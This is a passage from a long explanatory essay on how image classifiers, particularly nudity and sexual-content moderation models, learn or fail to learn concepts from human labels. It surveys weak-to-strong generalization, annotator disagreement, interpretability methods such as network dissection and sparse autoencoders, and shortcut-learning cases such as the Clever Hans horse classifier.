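| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students were more accurate than their supervisor, so a model can be more accurate than its labels even when the errors are not random. But the bad labels still lowered the stronger student's accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

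It is less clear how far this result extends to larger training sets. AlexNet always gives the same answer to the same picture, so a student that minimised the loss perfectly would copy every mistake. Burns and colleagues also say that, with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation. The students presumably did better because they had limited data and could not easily reproduce AlexNet's errors. In a separate experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues varied the type of error in the labels but kept their accuracy fixed. Students were much more accurate than labels with random errors, but hardly more accurate than labels whose errors they could easily imitate.

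Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a simple class of students, those whose output is a linear function of the labels they learn from. Such a student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. If this carries over to real networks, training would not filter out annotators' error of labelling breastfeeding as sexual, because a network that can recognise breastfeeding can also learn that error. Li and Cai also show that disagreement among supervisors gives no information about an error they all share, however many unlabelled pictures are available. To find that error, the platform needs some labels from a source it has reason to trust.

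A change in the mix of pictures can also cancel the student's advantage over its teacher. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider pictures whose background usually matches their class, such as cows in pastures and camels in deserts. If pictures that break this pattern are equally common in the weak teacher's training data and in the pictures it labels for the student, the student always improves on its teacher, given enough pictures. As the two shares move apart, the improvement shrinks, and the student can fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited teacher-labelled pictures. This could happen to a platform that trains one model on old uploads and uses it to label new ones for a student.

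### Distinctions the labels leave out

The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so many different patterns of internal activity give the same loss. Suppose the last layer of a two-category classifier receives 512 numbers and computes its score only from their weighted sum. The 512 numbers can change in 511 independent ways without changing that sum. The network could use these changes to record whether the picture shows a beach or a bedroom, and the loss would be the same as if it recorded nothing.

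A positive reason to expect finer distinctions is that frogs, birds and cats look very different, so a network trained to label them all "animal" probably detects them in different ways and combines the results later. Nakkiran and Bansal's experiment supports this, because their network's errors were largely confined to cats even though it never received the label "cat". That pattern would be very unlikely if the network couldn't distinguish cats from dogs.

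Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network learns distinctions that its labels leave out. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a network on the five labels. A clustering program then divided each pair into two groups, using the network's activity just before the last layer and none of the original labels. A simple classifier trained on those groups recovered the original ten classes with 93% accuracy, about what the same kind of network achieves when it trains on all ten labels.

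However, if training continues after a network has fitted every label, its representations of pictures with the same label become nearly identical, which researchers call neural collapse. Yang and colleagues saw ten clusters form early in training and then merge into five, but each of the five still had two visible halves after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

Networks learn some structure from images even when the labels contain no information. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks first on random labels and then on a second task. The early training hurt under some conditions, but it sometimes helped with the second task, and that benefit must have come from the images.

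So a model can learn distinctions that no annotator made, but it is less clear how far this applies to moderation. Dogs look nothing like aeroplanes, and Yang and colleagues told their clustering program to look for two groups in each pair. A breastfeeding photograph and a pornographic one may have much more in common, and a network trained with only the label "sexual" for both is less likely to distinguish them. Researchers have found detectors for particular objects in networks trained only to name scenes, but someone has to look inside each model to find out what it represents.

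A distinction inside the network also doesn't help the user if the last layer doesn't use it. The breastfeeding photograph still gets a high score and the post still comes down. But the mistake should be easier to fix. If the network already represents the two kinds of picture differently, engineers can probably correct the mistake with a modest number of new labels and a new last layer, as Burns and colleagues did with DINO.

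### Matching the labels without the concept

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one. A standard network learned to reproduce all of the random labels, but on new pictures it was right only 9.78% of the time, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a larger network learned to reproduce 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Networks also learned the labels of pictures made of random pixels. A network can therefore match all its training labels without having learned any concept.

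This is why engineers test on pictures the model has not seen. With the real labels, the same CIFAR-10 network got up to 89% of new pictures right, which memorising could not achieve. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the puzzle of why a network flexible enough to fit any labels still does well on new pictures. Limited flexibility cannot explain this, so something about the way training works on real photographs must favour functions that carry over to new ones. But more than one function may carry over, and test accuracy doesn't identify which of them the network has learned.

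The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general problem in the 1950s with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone first examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Before that date, every emerald anyone has examined is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined later. Goodman answered that people have a long record of making predictions with "green" and none with "grue".

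Instead of such a record, a network has an inductive bias, which is the tendency of its training method to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the labels just as well. In a collection without drawings, for example, "nude" and "nude in a photograph but not in a drawing" both fit every label. Goodman's emerald example is about what a learner will do when the pictures change. For a platform, that question is more urgent than what the learner's state means today, which is the question in Fodor's fox example.

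Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) applies the problem to AI. Bill Hibbard had suggested training machines to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would never mistake those for people. Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is trivial, and the difficulty is deciding which category a new one belongs in. If the training set contains smiles, frowns, cats and boats, the labels don't settle whether a molecular smiley face counts as a smile.

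If each pixel in a 256 by 256 image is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to divide them into two groups is 2 raised to that number. Any feasible set of labels would still be consistent with a vast number of those divisions.

The essay also contains the best-known story about a classifier learning the wrong thing. In the story, the US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it classified all 100 held-back photographs correctly. But it did no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said that he had never found an original source and that the story might not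 be true.

The story of a neural network that was trained to spot tanks but learned to detect something else in the photos is almost certainly untrue. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the writer Gwern collects versions going back decades and finds that they contradict one another. In some, the network detects clouds, and in others it detects the angle of the shadows or the way the film was developed. Sometimes the task is to tell American tanks from Russian ones. Gwern traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s about early neural network research. Fredkin was speculating, and the researchers had built their data set to avoid the problem. Gwern concludes that biased data sets are a real but exaggerated danger and that people should cite real cases, since later experiments on shortcuts provide plenty.

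The reasoning in the tank story holds even if the story is untrue. If the tanks in a set of photographs were all taken on cloudy days, and the scenes without tanks on sunny days, photographs held back from that set for testing will have the same pattern. Testing a classifier on them can rule out memorising, but it can't show whether the classifier has learned to detect tanks or cloudy days. That requires photographs of cloudy days without tanks or sunny days with them.

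Critics have since replied to Yudkowsky that language models get his example right, answering no when asked whether covering the galaxy in tiny smiley faces would be good. They argue that counting possible concepts was misleading because training does not choose among them at random. Defenders answer that Yudkowsky never doubted that a capable machine could work out what people mean. A model trained to please human raters would give the answer they like, so its answer doesn't show which category guides its behaviour elsewhere.

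The critics are right about the counting argument. It proves that labels alone do not determine what a network learns, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a network learns the wrong thing, and Zhang and colleagues' 89% figure shows that training often does far better than a random choice would. The language models are weaker evidence about image classifiers, because they were trained on a vast amount of writing about smiles, faces and pictures of faces, while a smile detector is trained only on photographs sorted into two groups.

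In another of Yudkowsky's examples, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether to switch off a patient's life support, because nobody in ancient Greece had to consider the question. Similarly, annotators who labelled nude photographs before image generators existed never had to decide what to do about a realistic fake of a real person, but a model trained on their labels will still give such a picture a score.

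### Whose labels they are

The derivation treats the annotators as one group with a single distribution of labels. This is a reasonable simplification for everyday objects. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), more than 80% of CIFAR-10's test images had an uncertainty score below 0.1, which means that people mostly chose the official label.

Judgements of harm are much more divided. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. These raters judged 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with its prompt. Of the images, 300 were in a sexually explicit category, 250 were violent and 450 concerned bias. The raters' agreement was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose images that had divided an earlier panel, so ordinary uploads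 would produce more agreement. But platforms most need correct labels for the images that divide people.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Rastogi and colleagues found that a woman's rating was higher than a man's with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters the figure was 0.57. For the youngest and oldest raters it was only 0.503, which is statistically detectable but too small to matter. The figure for gender fell to 0.52 when people rated how harmful others would find the image instead of how harmful they found it themselves. So the labels depend on both how the question is worded and who answers it.

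These differences are modest for any one pair of raters, but a small shift in how a whole group labels can reverse a model's top answer. If one group of annotators calls a type of photograph "sexual" 55% of the time and another does so 45% of the time, ideal models trained on their labels will give opposite top answers for every photograph of that type. Any tendency to see women's bodies as more sexual than men's would pass into the model in the same way.

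Using expert raters does not remove the problem. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compares expert raters with a more varied group. On average, just over four experts gave the same answer to an image. On images that the experts unanimously called safe, young White men tended to agree with them, while South Asian women in the oldest group rated many of the images as more harmful. Unanimous experts may be applying the policy correctly or they may share a blind spot, and their agreement cannot show which.

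Even labels for plain objects contain many mistakes. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators recheck ImageNet's validation pictures, which researchers use to test classifiers, and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the pictures showed objects from several categories, though each had a single label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. The single label often came from the search query that had fetched the picture, so a network trained on ImageNet partly learns which pictures a search engine once returned for a word. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) summarises an earlier audit that estimated the error at about 20%. Volkov's annotators had limits too, since all of them were European and had to look up unfamiliar items such as the abaya.

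Mistakes in the labels can make a model look worse than it is. ImageNet-Hard is a collection of pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) checks the pictures in it that Volkov and colleagues had also annotated and finds that 32% of these have no correct label. A platform would therefore do well to have people relabel its classifier's apparent mistakes before concluding that the model lacks a concept.

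### Learning from captions and unlabelled images

Burns and colleagues' DINO student models had first learned from images alone. With only a new last layer and about 40 correct labels for each category, the stronger one identified 74.9% of new pictures. It already made nearly all the distinctions it needed before it received any labels. In a model like this, labels are used to select and name existing distinctions, so the argument that annotators must have put every distinction there does not apply.

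Training on captions can reward a model for learning distinctions that the single label "sexual" permits but does not reward. CLIP, the strong student in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification* (2025), learned by matching pictures with their accompanying text. During training, the model has to pick out a picture's own caption from among many others. If one picture's caption mentions a mother nursing her baby and another's describes a sex act, confusing the two raises the loss.

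However, the derivation also applies to captions, because people wrote them. The ideal model reproduces the way people match words with pictures, so if people describe women in more sexual terms than men, the model learns to do the same. Captions do come from far more people than a team of annotators, and those people wrote for many different purposes, so an error that annotators share because of their instructions is unlikely to appear in captions in the same form.

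The ImageNet audit offers some evidence that this makes a difference. When Volkov and colleagues scored models against the corrected labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained by ordinary supervised learning and by 5–6% for large models trained on images and text. The supervised models probably gained less because they had learned the collection's peculiarities from its training labels, which had already raised their scores on the original labels. In an earlier case study on difficult pictures, the team's annotators reviewed cases where GPT-4o had disagreed with them. About half the time, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

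A model can correct its annotators in this way when identifying a snake in a picture, because the right answer doesn't depend on them. But the platform decides whether a breastfeeding photograph may stay up. A model trained on captions may recognise breastfeeding accurately and still need the platform's labels or written policy to determine whether to flag it.

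## Looking inside a network for the concept

A classifier's score doesn't show which distinctions the network makes internally. Engineers can record every number the network computes to produce that score, which nobody can do with a human moderator, but it is harder to work out what the numbers represent.

### Naming units

A unit is the part of a layer that produces one map of where a pattern occurs. An obvious way to name a unit is to look at the pictures that activate it most strongly and guess what they have in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the guess with a measurement. To find out whether a unit detects lamps, for example, they:

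1. took a collection of pictures with labels for more than a thousand concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours
2. ran the pictures through the network and recorded the unit's map for each one
3. found the level that the unit's activity exceeded at only 0.5% of all positions, and marked the regions above that level
4. counted the pixels that were in both a marked region and a lamp, and divided by the number that were in either
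5. did the same for every other concept and named the unit after the one with the highest result, provided it was above 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the marked regions and the lamps each covered 100 pixels, they would need to share only eight. Bau and colleagues therefore asked people to check the names. The test covered only units that people had been able to interpret. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic names.

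The method found object detectors in networks trained only to sort photographs into scenes, such as kitchen or coast. One of these networks had a unit that detected table lamps. Scene networks had more kinds of detector than networks trained on ImageNet's object categories, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues found a unit for aeroplanes in another scene network. The training labels included "airfield", "hangar" and "runway" but not "aeroplane". On ImageNet, which the network had never seen, a simple threshold on the unit's activity distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that a network can learn a category its annotators never used.

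The detectors a network develops depend on its training task. In the 2017 study, networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. If so, a nudity classifier would have units for anything that helps predict its annotators' labels, which might include beds as well as bodies.

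Failing to find a unit for a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. The labelled collection may not include the concept, in which case the unit gets no name or the name of something similar. The program labelled one unit a crosswalk detector, for example, where people saw horizontal lines in the unit's pictures. A network can also spread a concept over many units. Bau and colleagues demonstrated this by applying a random rotation to the outputs of a layer's 256 units. The number of distinct concepts that matched single units fell by 80%, although the network could still classify pictures exactly as well as before because a later layer can undo the rotation.

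A unit that fires for its concept can also fire for many other things. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, measured this for 64 units in a scene classifier. One unit was labelled "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a motorway. It was active for 96% of pictures that showed one, but also for 85% of pictures that didn't. The 85% fell to 20% when they counted only activity above 40% of the unit's maximum, and to 3% above 60%.

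Groups of units were more selective than single units. One of the four "skyscraper" units was active for 55% of pictures without a skyscraper. All four were active together for only 13% of those pictures, but for 81% of pictures with a skyscraper.

In Dalal and colleagues' study, the "buffet" unit exceeded 20% of its maximum activation for 12% of pictures without a buffet. They treat such percentages as the chance that a detection is wrong, but they are false positive rates, which measure how often the unit responds to pictures without a buffet. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet, at least 92% of the detections at that threshold are wrong.

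Later methods need no collection of labelled images. *CLIP-Dissect* uses a model trained on images and text to describe units with an open-ended list of concepts. Researchers can therefore look for concepts that nobody has labelled in images, but the name given to a unit depends on how the second model represents the concept.

### Switching units off

Even an accurate name for what a unit detects doesn't show that the network uses the unit. A unit could detect aeroplanes but have no effect on whether the network chooses "runway" or "hangar". To test this, researchers can set a unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network as it was, and see which decisions change.

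In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues switched off the 512 units in the last convolutional layer one at a time. Each time, they measured how well the network could still distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. The four units that mattered most were detectors for snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units switched off | Accuracy on "ski resort" |
|---|---|
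| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% |

Switching off the 20 units most important for one scene hardly affected the network's average accuracy over all 365 scenes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Switching off a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. This is what one would expect if the network recognises a scene by combining a few detectors.

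The experiment shows that the decision depends on the "snow" unit, but not that the unit responds specifically to snow. If it responded to any large white surface, switching it off would still reduce accuracy on ski resorts. Similarly, switching off a nudity classifier's "skin" unit couldn't show whether the unit responds to bare skin or to any smooth, skin-coloured surface, such as a dune.

Bau and colleagues also examined a network that had learned, without any labels, to generate pictures of churches. When they switched off 20 of its tree units, the area covered by trees in its pictures fell by 53.3%, and the network filled in the walls behind them. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to the sky. The effect of the door units therefore depended on information about where doors belong. Philosophers such as Brandom require concepts to be connected to one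 another, and this network comes closer to that than a detector that works in isolation.

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned Fodor's requirements for concepts into four tests. They tested five models on pictures of simple shapes in 18 categories with invented names such as "dax". Each category combined a layout (vertical, horizontal or ring), a shape (oval, rectangle or polygon) and an edge (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Three of the models had already been trained on photographs.

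| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The model's answer changes correctly when only the layout, shape or edge changes | About 98% correct |
| Reuse | A detector for "vertical" trained on some categories also works on others | Passed, with about 75% accuracy in the harder version |
| Modularity | Removing layout from the representation leaves shape and edge intact | Largely passed |
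| Causality | After layout has gone, the model can't distinguish categories that differ only in layout | All five models failed |

To run the last two tests, Lovering and Pavlick trained simple classifiers to read the layout from the model's internal activity. They then removed the direction in that activity that best separated one layout from another. The layout classifiers stopped working, but the classifier that named the categories still distinguished daxes from their vertical counterparts far more often than chance, so it must have been using information about layout from elsewhere in the representation.

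This result may come from a fault in the removal method rather than in the models. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can read, and Lovering and Pavlick reported results after removing a single direction. When they removed more directions, the models got worse at everything. They accept that a better tool might give a different result.

The two studies also searched in opposite orders. Bau and colleagues first found the units whose removal did the most damage and then looked up their concept labels, so the units they described were bound to matter. Lovering and Pavlick first located a concept and then tested whether the network used it in its decision. Someone checking whether a classifier's verdict depends on nudity has to start with the concept, as Lovering and Pavlick did, and may find units that detect nudity well but that the verdict doesn't need.

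### Comparing similarities with human judgements

Another approach tests which pictures a network treats as alike, so researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance. Psychologists study this in people with the odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. For a network, researchers compare the internal activity each picture produces, find the most similar pair, and count the third picture as the odd one out.

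*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared 4.7 million human choices with 20 million from VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet. For each set, a program searched for a small number of dimensions, such as how round or how food-related an object is, that could predict the choices. It found 68 for people and 70 for the network. Two experts judged whether each dimension was about appearance or meaning. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while the network relied much more on appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same bias.

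The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55, which Mahner and colleagues call moderate. But dimensions that appeared to match could differ in detail. Some animals scored very low on the network's "animal" dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high, probably because photographs of animals often contain cages.

The usual checks had made the network's dimensions look sound. Heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the pictures, and artificial pictures generated to score high on a dimension matched the name people had given it. Mahner and colleagues found the problem only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. A platform could do the same with a "nudity" dimension, and would learn more from the disagreements than from the pictures that score highest on it.

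A larger study gives a more favourable picture. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how often each one reappeared in other models. People then labelled a sample of the dimensions:

- Of the dimensions that were most widely shared, people described 80% as being about meaning, or about both meaning and appearance. They could make no sense of 4%.
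- Of the dimensions that were most specific to one model, they could make no sense of 78%.

The shared dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices better, with 42% accuracy, compared with 37% for the model-specific ones and 33% for guessing. Neither the type of network nor the amount of training data explained which models had more shared dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions and also found that some of those shared across networks carry meaning as well as simple image statistics.

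Models seem to converge on some categories that people recognise. However, the dimensions specific to each model affected which pictures it treated as similar just as much as the shared dimensions did. If nudity classifiers are like the models in this study, much of what determines which pictures they treat as similar makes no sense to people and differs from one vendor's product to the next.

How closely networks match people also depends on how broad the categories are. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels of abstraction. The table shows how often networks made the same choice as the majority of people, alongside the level of agreement among people.

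| Pictures to compare | Networks | People |
|---|---|---|
| From very different categories | 36–57% | 62% |
| From within one category | 46–63% | 66% |
| From either side of a class boundary | 82–94% for classifiers and image-text models | 89% |

The networks were good at separating classes, which is what their labels train them to do, but poor at grouping related classes into broader categories. One classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. This matters for moderation because "sexual" is a broad category. Hive's "explicit" category alone covers things that look as different as textbook drawings and sex toys. A network that groups pictures by appearance has to learn each kind separately, and is less likely to recognise a new kind.

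This weakness can be partly corrected. Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a "teacher" model on human odd-one-out choices, used it to label a much larger set of pictures, and adjusted other networks to match those labels. The adjusted networks agreed with people on the broad categories 66–69% of the time. This is more often than people agree with one another, which is possible because the test compares each network with the majority choice. The adjusted networks were also better at ordinary classification, including on photographs chosen to mislead classifiers. Two Gemini models, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better unadjusted networks or slightly better, though Google has since replaced both.

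Knowing which categories a network treats as similar can also help to predict its mistakes. In the last layer of a classifier, each category has its own list of weights. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compared these lists to find which categories a network treats as similar, then checked which ones it confused. The similarities matched the confusions best in networks whose similar categories were also close relatives in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific.

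An engineer could use this method to predict which categories a classifier is likely to confuse before testing it on any pictures. It would work for a classifier with many categories, such as "underwear", "swimwear" and "nudity". It is no use for Yahoo's classifier, which has only two categories to compare, and it can't predict errors on things that have no category, such as dunes.

### Networks trained with text

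CLIP, which was trained by matching pictures with captions, has units that respond to the same subject in very different forms. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes the best-known example, a "Spider-Man" neuron, or unit, that responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings, and to a picture of the word "spider". The paper compares it with a face detector in an older classifier, which responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of them.

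The inspiration came from neuroscience. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a 2005 study found a human brain cell that fired for pictures of the actor Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors. OpenAI made the same comparison when it announced that it had found similar neurons in CLIP.

Later work found more cases of this kind. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) cites research on features that respond to themes such as death or music, even when the pictures look nothing alike. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) found neurons in CLIP's earlier layers that respond to both a colour and its written name.

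These neurons come closer to representing a concept than a detector tied to one appearance does. A model like CLIP is better placed to handle drawings, which Yahoo left out of its classifier's scope. But the neurons also respond to a word as if it were the thing it names, so someone can make CLIP misclassify an object by sticking a label with the wrong word on it. Similarly, a neuron for nudity might respond to a beach sign that says "no nudity". CLIP also has some of the older networks' bias towards appearance, although Mahner and colleagues found that the bias was smaller than in the other networks they compared.

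Many units respond to several unrelated things, in CLIP as in other networks. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept becomes a combination of units, and the combinations overlap. Researchers now try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that they train on the activity of the first. If x is the list of numbers from one layer, the autoencoder computes a longer list z, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

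z = σ(W₁(x − b)),  x̂ = W₂z + b

Here W₁, W₂ and b are weights that training adjusts, and σ is a simple function that sets many of the entries in z to zero. Training minimises the difference between x and x̂ while either penalising each nonzero entry in z or fixing how many entries may be nonzero. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will then correspond to one concept. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found meaningful features in several kinds of vision model and used them to steer an image generator's output.

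Nothing in the training refers to human concepts, so researchers have to check whether the features match any. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) describes several ways they can fail to match. One concept can split into several features, so that a bird's striped belly is represented by one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature. A general feature can also fail to respond to cases that a more specialised feature covers.

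Klotz and colleagues first matched features with concepts that people had marked in pictures. They point out that a match could come from the background or from something else that tends to occur with the concept, so they also made pairs of pictures that differed in only one respect. If a bird's belly changes from plain to striped, the "striped" features should switch on and the "plain" ones should switch off. Autoencoders with more features matched the concepts better, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the picture changed. Klotz and colleagues recommend a moderate number of features.

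They also compared trained autoencoders with untrained ones, which had random weights. Of the measures they tested, only their own two could reliably tell trained from untrained. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) also questions the standard measures. Its authors gave a language model captions for small patches of pictures, along with how strongly each patch activated a feature, and asked it to explain what the feature detected. The score was how well the model could then use that explanation to predict the feature's activity in other pictures. They validated this score in a study with human users, and found that the standard measures agreed neither with it nor with one another. A vendor's claim that its model has "interpretable features" therefore means little unless the vendor explains how it checked.

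Adding an autoencoder to CLIP after training often reduces accuracy. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) instead builds sparsity into the training itself. The resulting model kept its performance and had features that people could interpret. If this works for other models, a platform could ask for a classifier trained to base its decisions on features that people can name.

### What a unit for "sexual" would prove

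Every classifier with a "sexual" category has an output unit that is active for pictures its annotators would call sexual, so finding another such unit just before the output adds almost no information. The aeroplane unit was informative because the network was trained without an aeroplane label. A unit for "sexual" would be informative for the same reason in a network trained on scenes or captions.

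A unit that detects sexual content would also be hard to identify. Network dissection compares a unit with regions of a picture, and sexual content often doesn't correspond to a particular region. Under Hive's definitions, for example, visible tongue makes a kiss suggestive, but the suggestiveness can't be located in a set of pixels. The method would probably name the unit after the closest concept in its collection, such as skin or a bed.

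Suppose a unit in the network passed every test for the concept of a sexual picture. It is active for sexual pictures and quiet for nearly all others, switching it off changes the network's verdict, and it responds when someone edits a picture only to make it sexual. Engineers could then say that the network distinguishes sexual pictures from others and uses that distinction. They still couldn't say that it draws the line where the moderation policy does, because the test results depend on which pictures someone labeled sexual. If that person labeled breastfeeding pictures sexual and the policy doesn't, a unit that responds to breastfeeding would still pass.

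Units that detect narrower concepts would be more useful to a platform. If engineers find a reliable breastfeeding detector inside a classifier that wrongly flags such photographs, they can try retraining only the last layer, which takes little compute. If a thorough search finds no sign of one, the platform probably needs many more labelled examples or a different model, and until then it should have a person review such pictures.

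## Testing which visual cues a decision depends on

A platform that buys its classifier from a vendor usually can't look inside it, but it can edit an image and see how that affects the score. This is the most direct way to find a shortcut, which is a cue that often appears with the correct label in the training data but isn't part of the concept. A pornographic website's watermark would be a shortcut for a nudity classifier.

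### Why test accuracy misses shortcuts

As in the tank story, test pictures held back from a collection have the same regularities as the training pictures. Suppose 95% of the nude pictures in a collection have a watermark and 5% of the safe ones do. A model that detects only the watermark gets 95% of the test pictures right. If a platform then runs it on holiday photographs, which have no watermarks, it will call them all safe, including the nudes. A bigger test set from the same collection would only measure the 95% more exactly.

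Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, writing for the company Aligned AI, built a real version of the legendary tank detector. They trained a version of CLIP on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones, and it separated the two perfectly. On new pictures in which brightness and tanks were less closely linked, many of those it rated as likely tanks had no tank in them. The post advertises a product and shows only a few dozen pictures, and they introduced the bias deliberately, so it proves only that a fairly modern network can fail in this way. Their remedy is still a good idea. They had a program look for a second explanation of the same labels, then picked out the pictures on which the two explanations disagreed most. A person can usually tell from a couple of those pictures which explanation is right.

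### The horse detector and the source tag

Researchers often describe a model that relies on a shortcut as a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

A well-known case in image classification also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a deep network first trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that uses hand-designed descriptions of small image patches instead of learning its own features. They did almost equally well on horses, with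 an average precision (a summary of precision at every level of recall) of 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

To see what the scores depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each score among the picture's pixels. In the deep network, the horse and rider had the largest shares. In the older model, the largest share often belonged to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag crediting their source. They confirmed this by editing pictures. When they removed the tag, the older model no longer labelled the picture a horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older model labelled it a horse.

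The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so relying on the tags raised the model's benchmark score. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, nobody had noticed the tags in almost a decade of using the collection. The older model also relied on other shortcuts. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

The team found a shortcut in the newer deep network too, when they sorted the heat maps for the whole collection into groups. They had missed it when they inspected heat maps one by one. The network needed square inputs, so the engineers had filled the margins of each picture by repeating its border pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain strips of blue, and the network had learned to use the strips. Changing the filling strongly affected its output.

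Lapuschkin and colleagues think the deep network didn't rely on the source tag because it had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel". Yahoo's nudity classifier was also first trained on ImageNet, so it may have some protection against oddities in Yahoo's own pictures. But ImageNet has no category for nudity, so that protection is probably weaker than it was for horses.

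### Familiar animals in unfamiliar places

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial tagging service three photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a score of 0.99 for cows in a pasture. For cows on a beach, its top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also by the sea, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs are only an illustration, though people often cite the beach cows as a finding.

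Beery and colleagues used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when they detect an animal's movement or heat. Camera traps suit the experiment because each camera's background hardly changes and no photographer chooses the shot. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on pictures from the same locations on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

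| Test pictures | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
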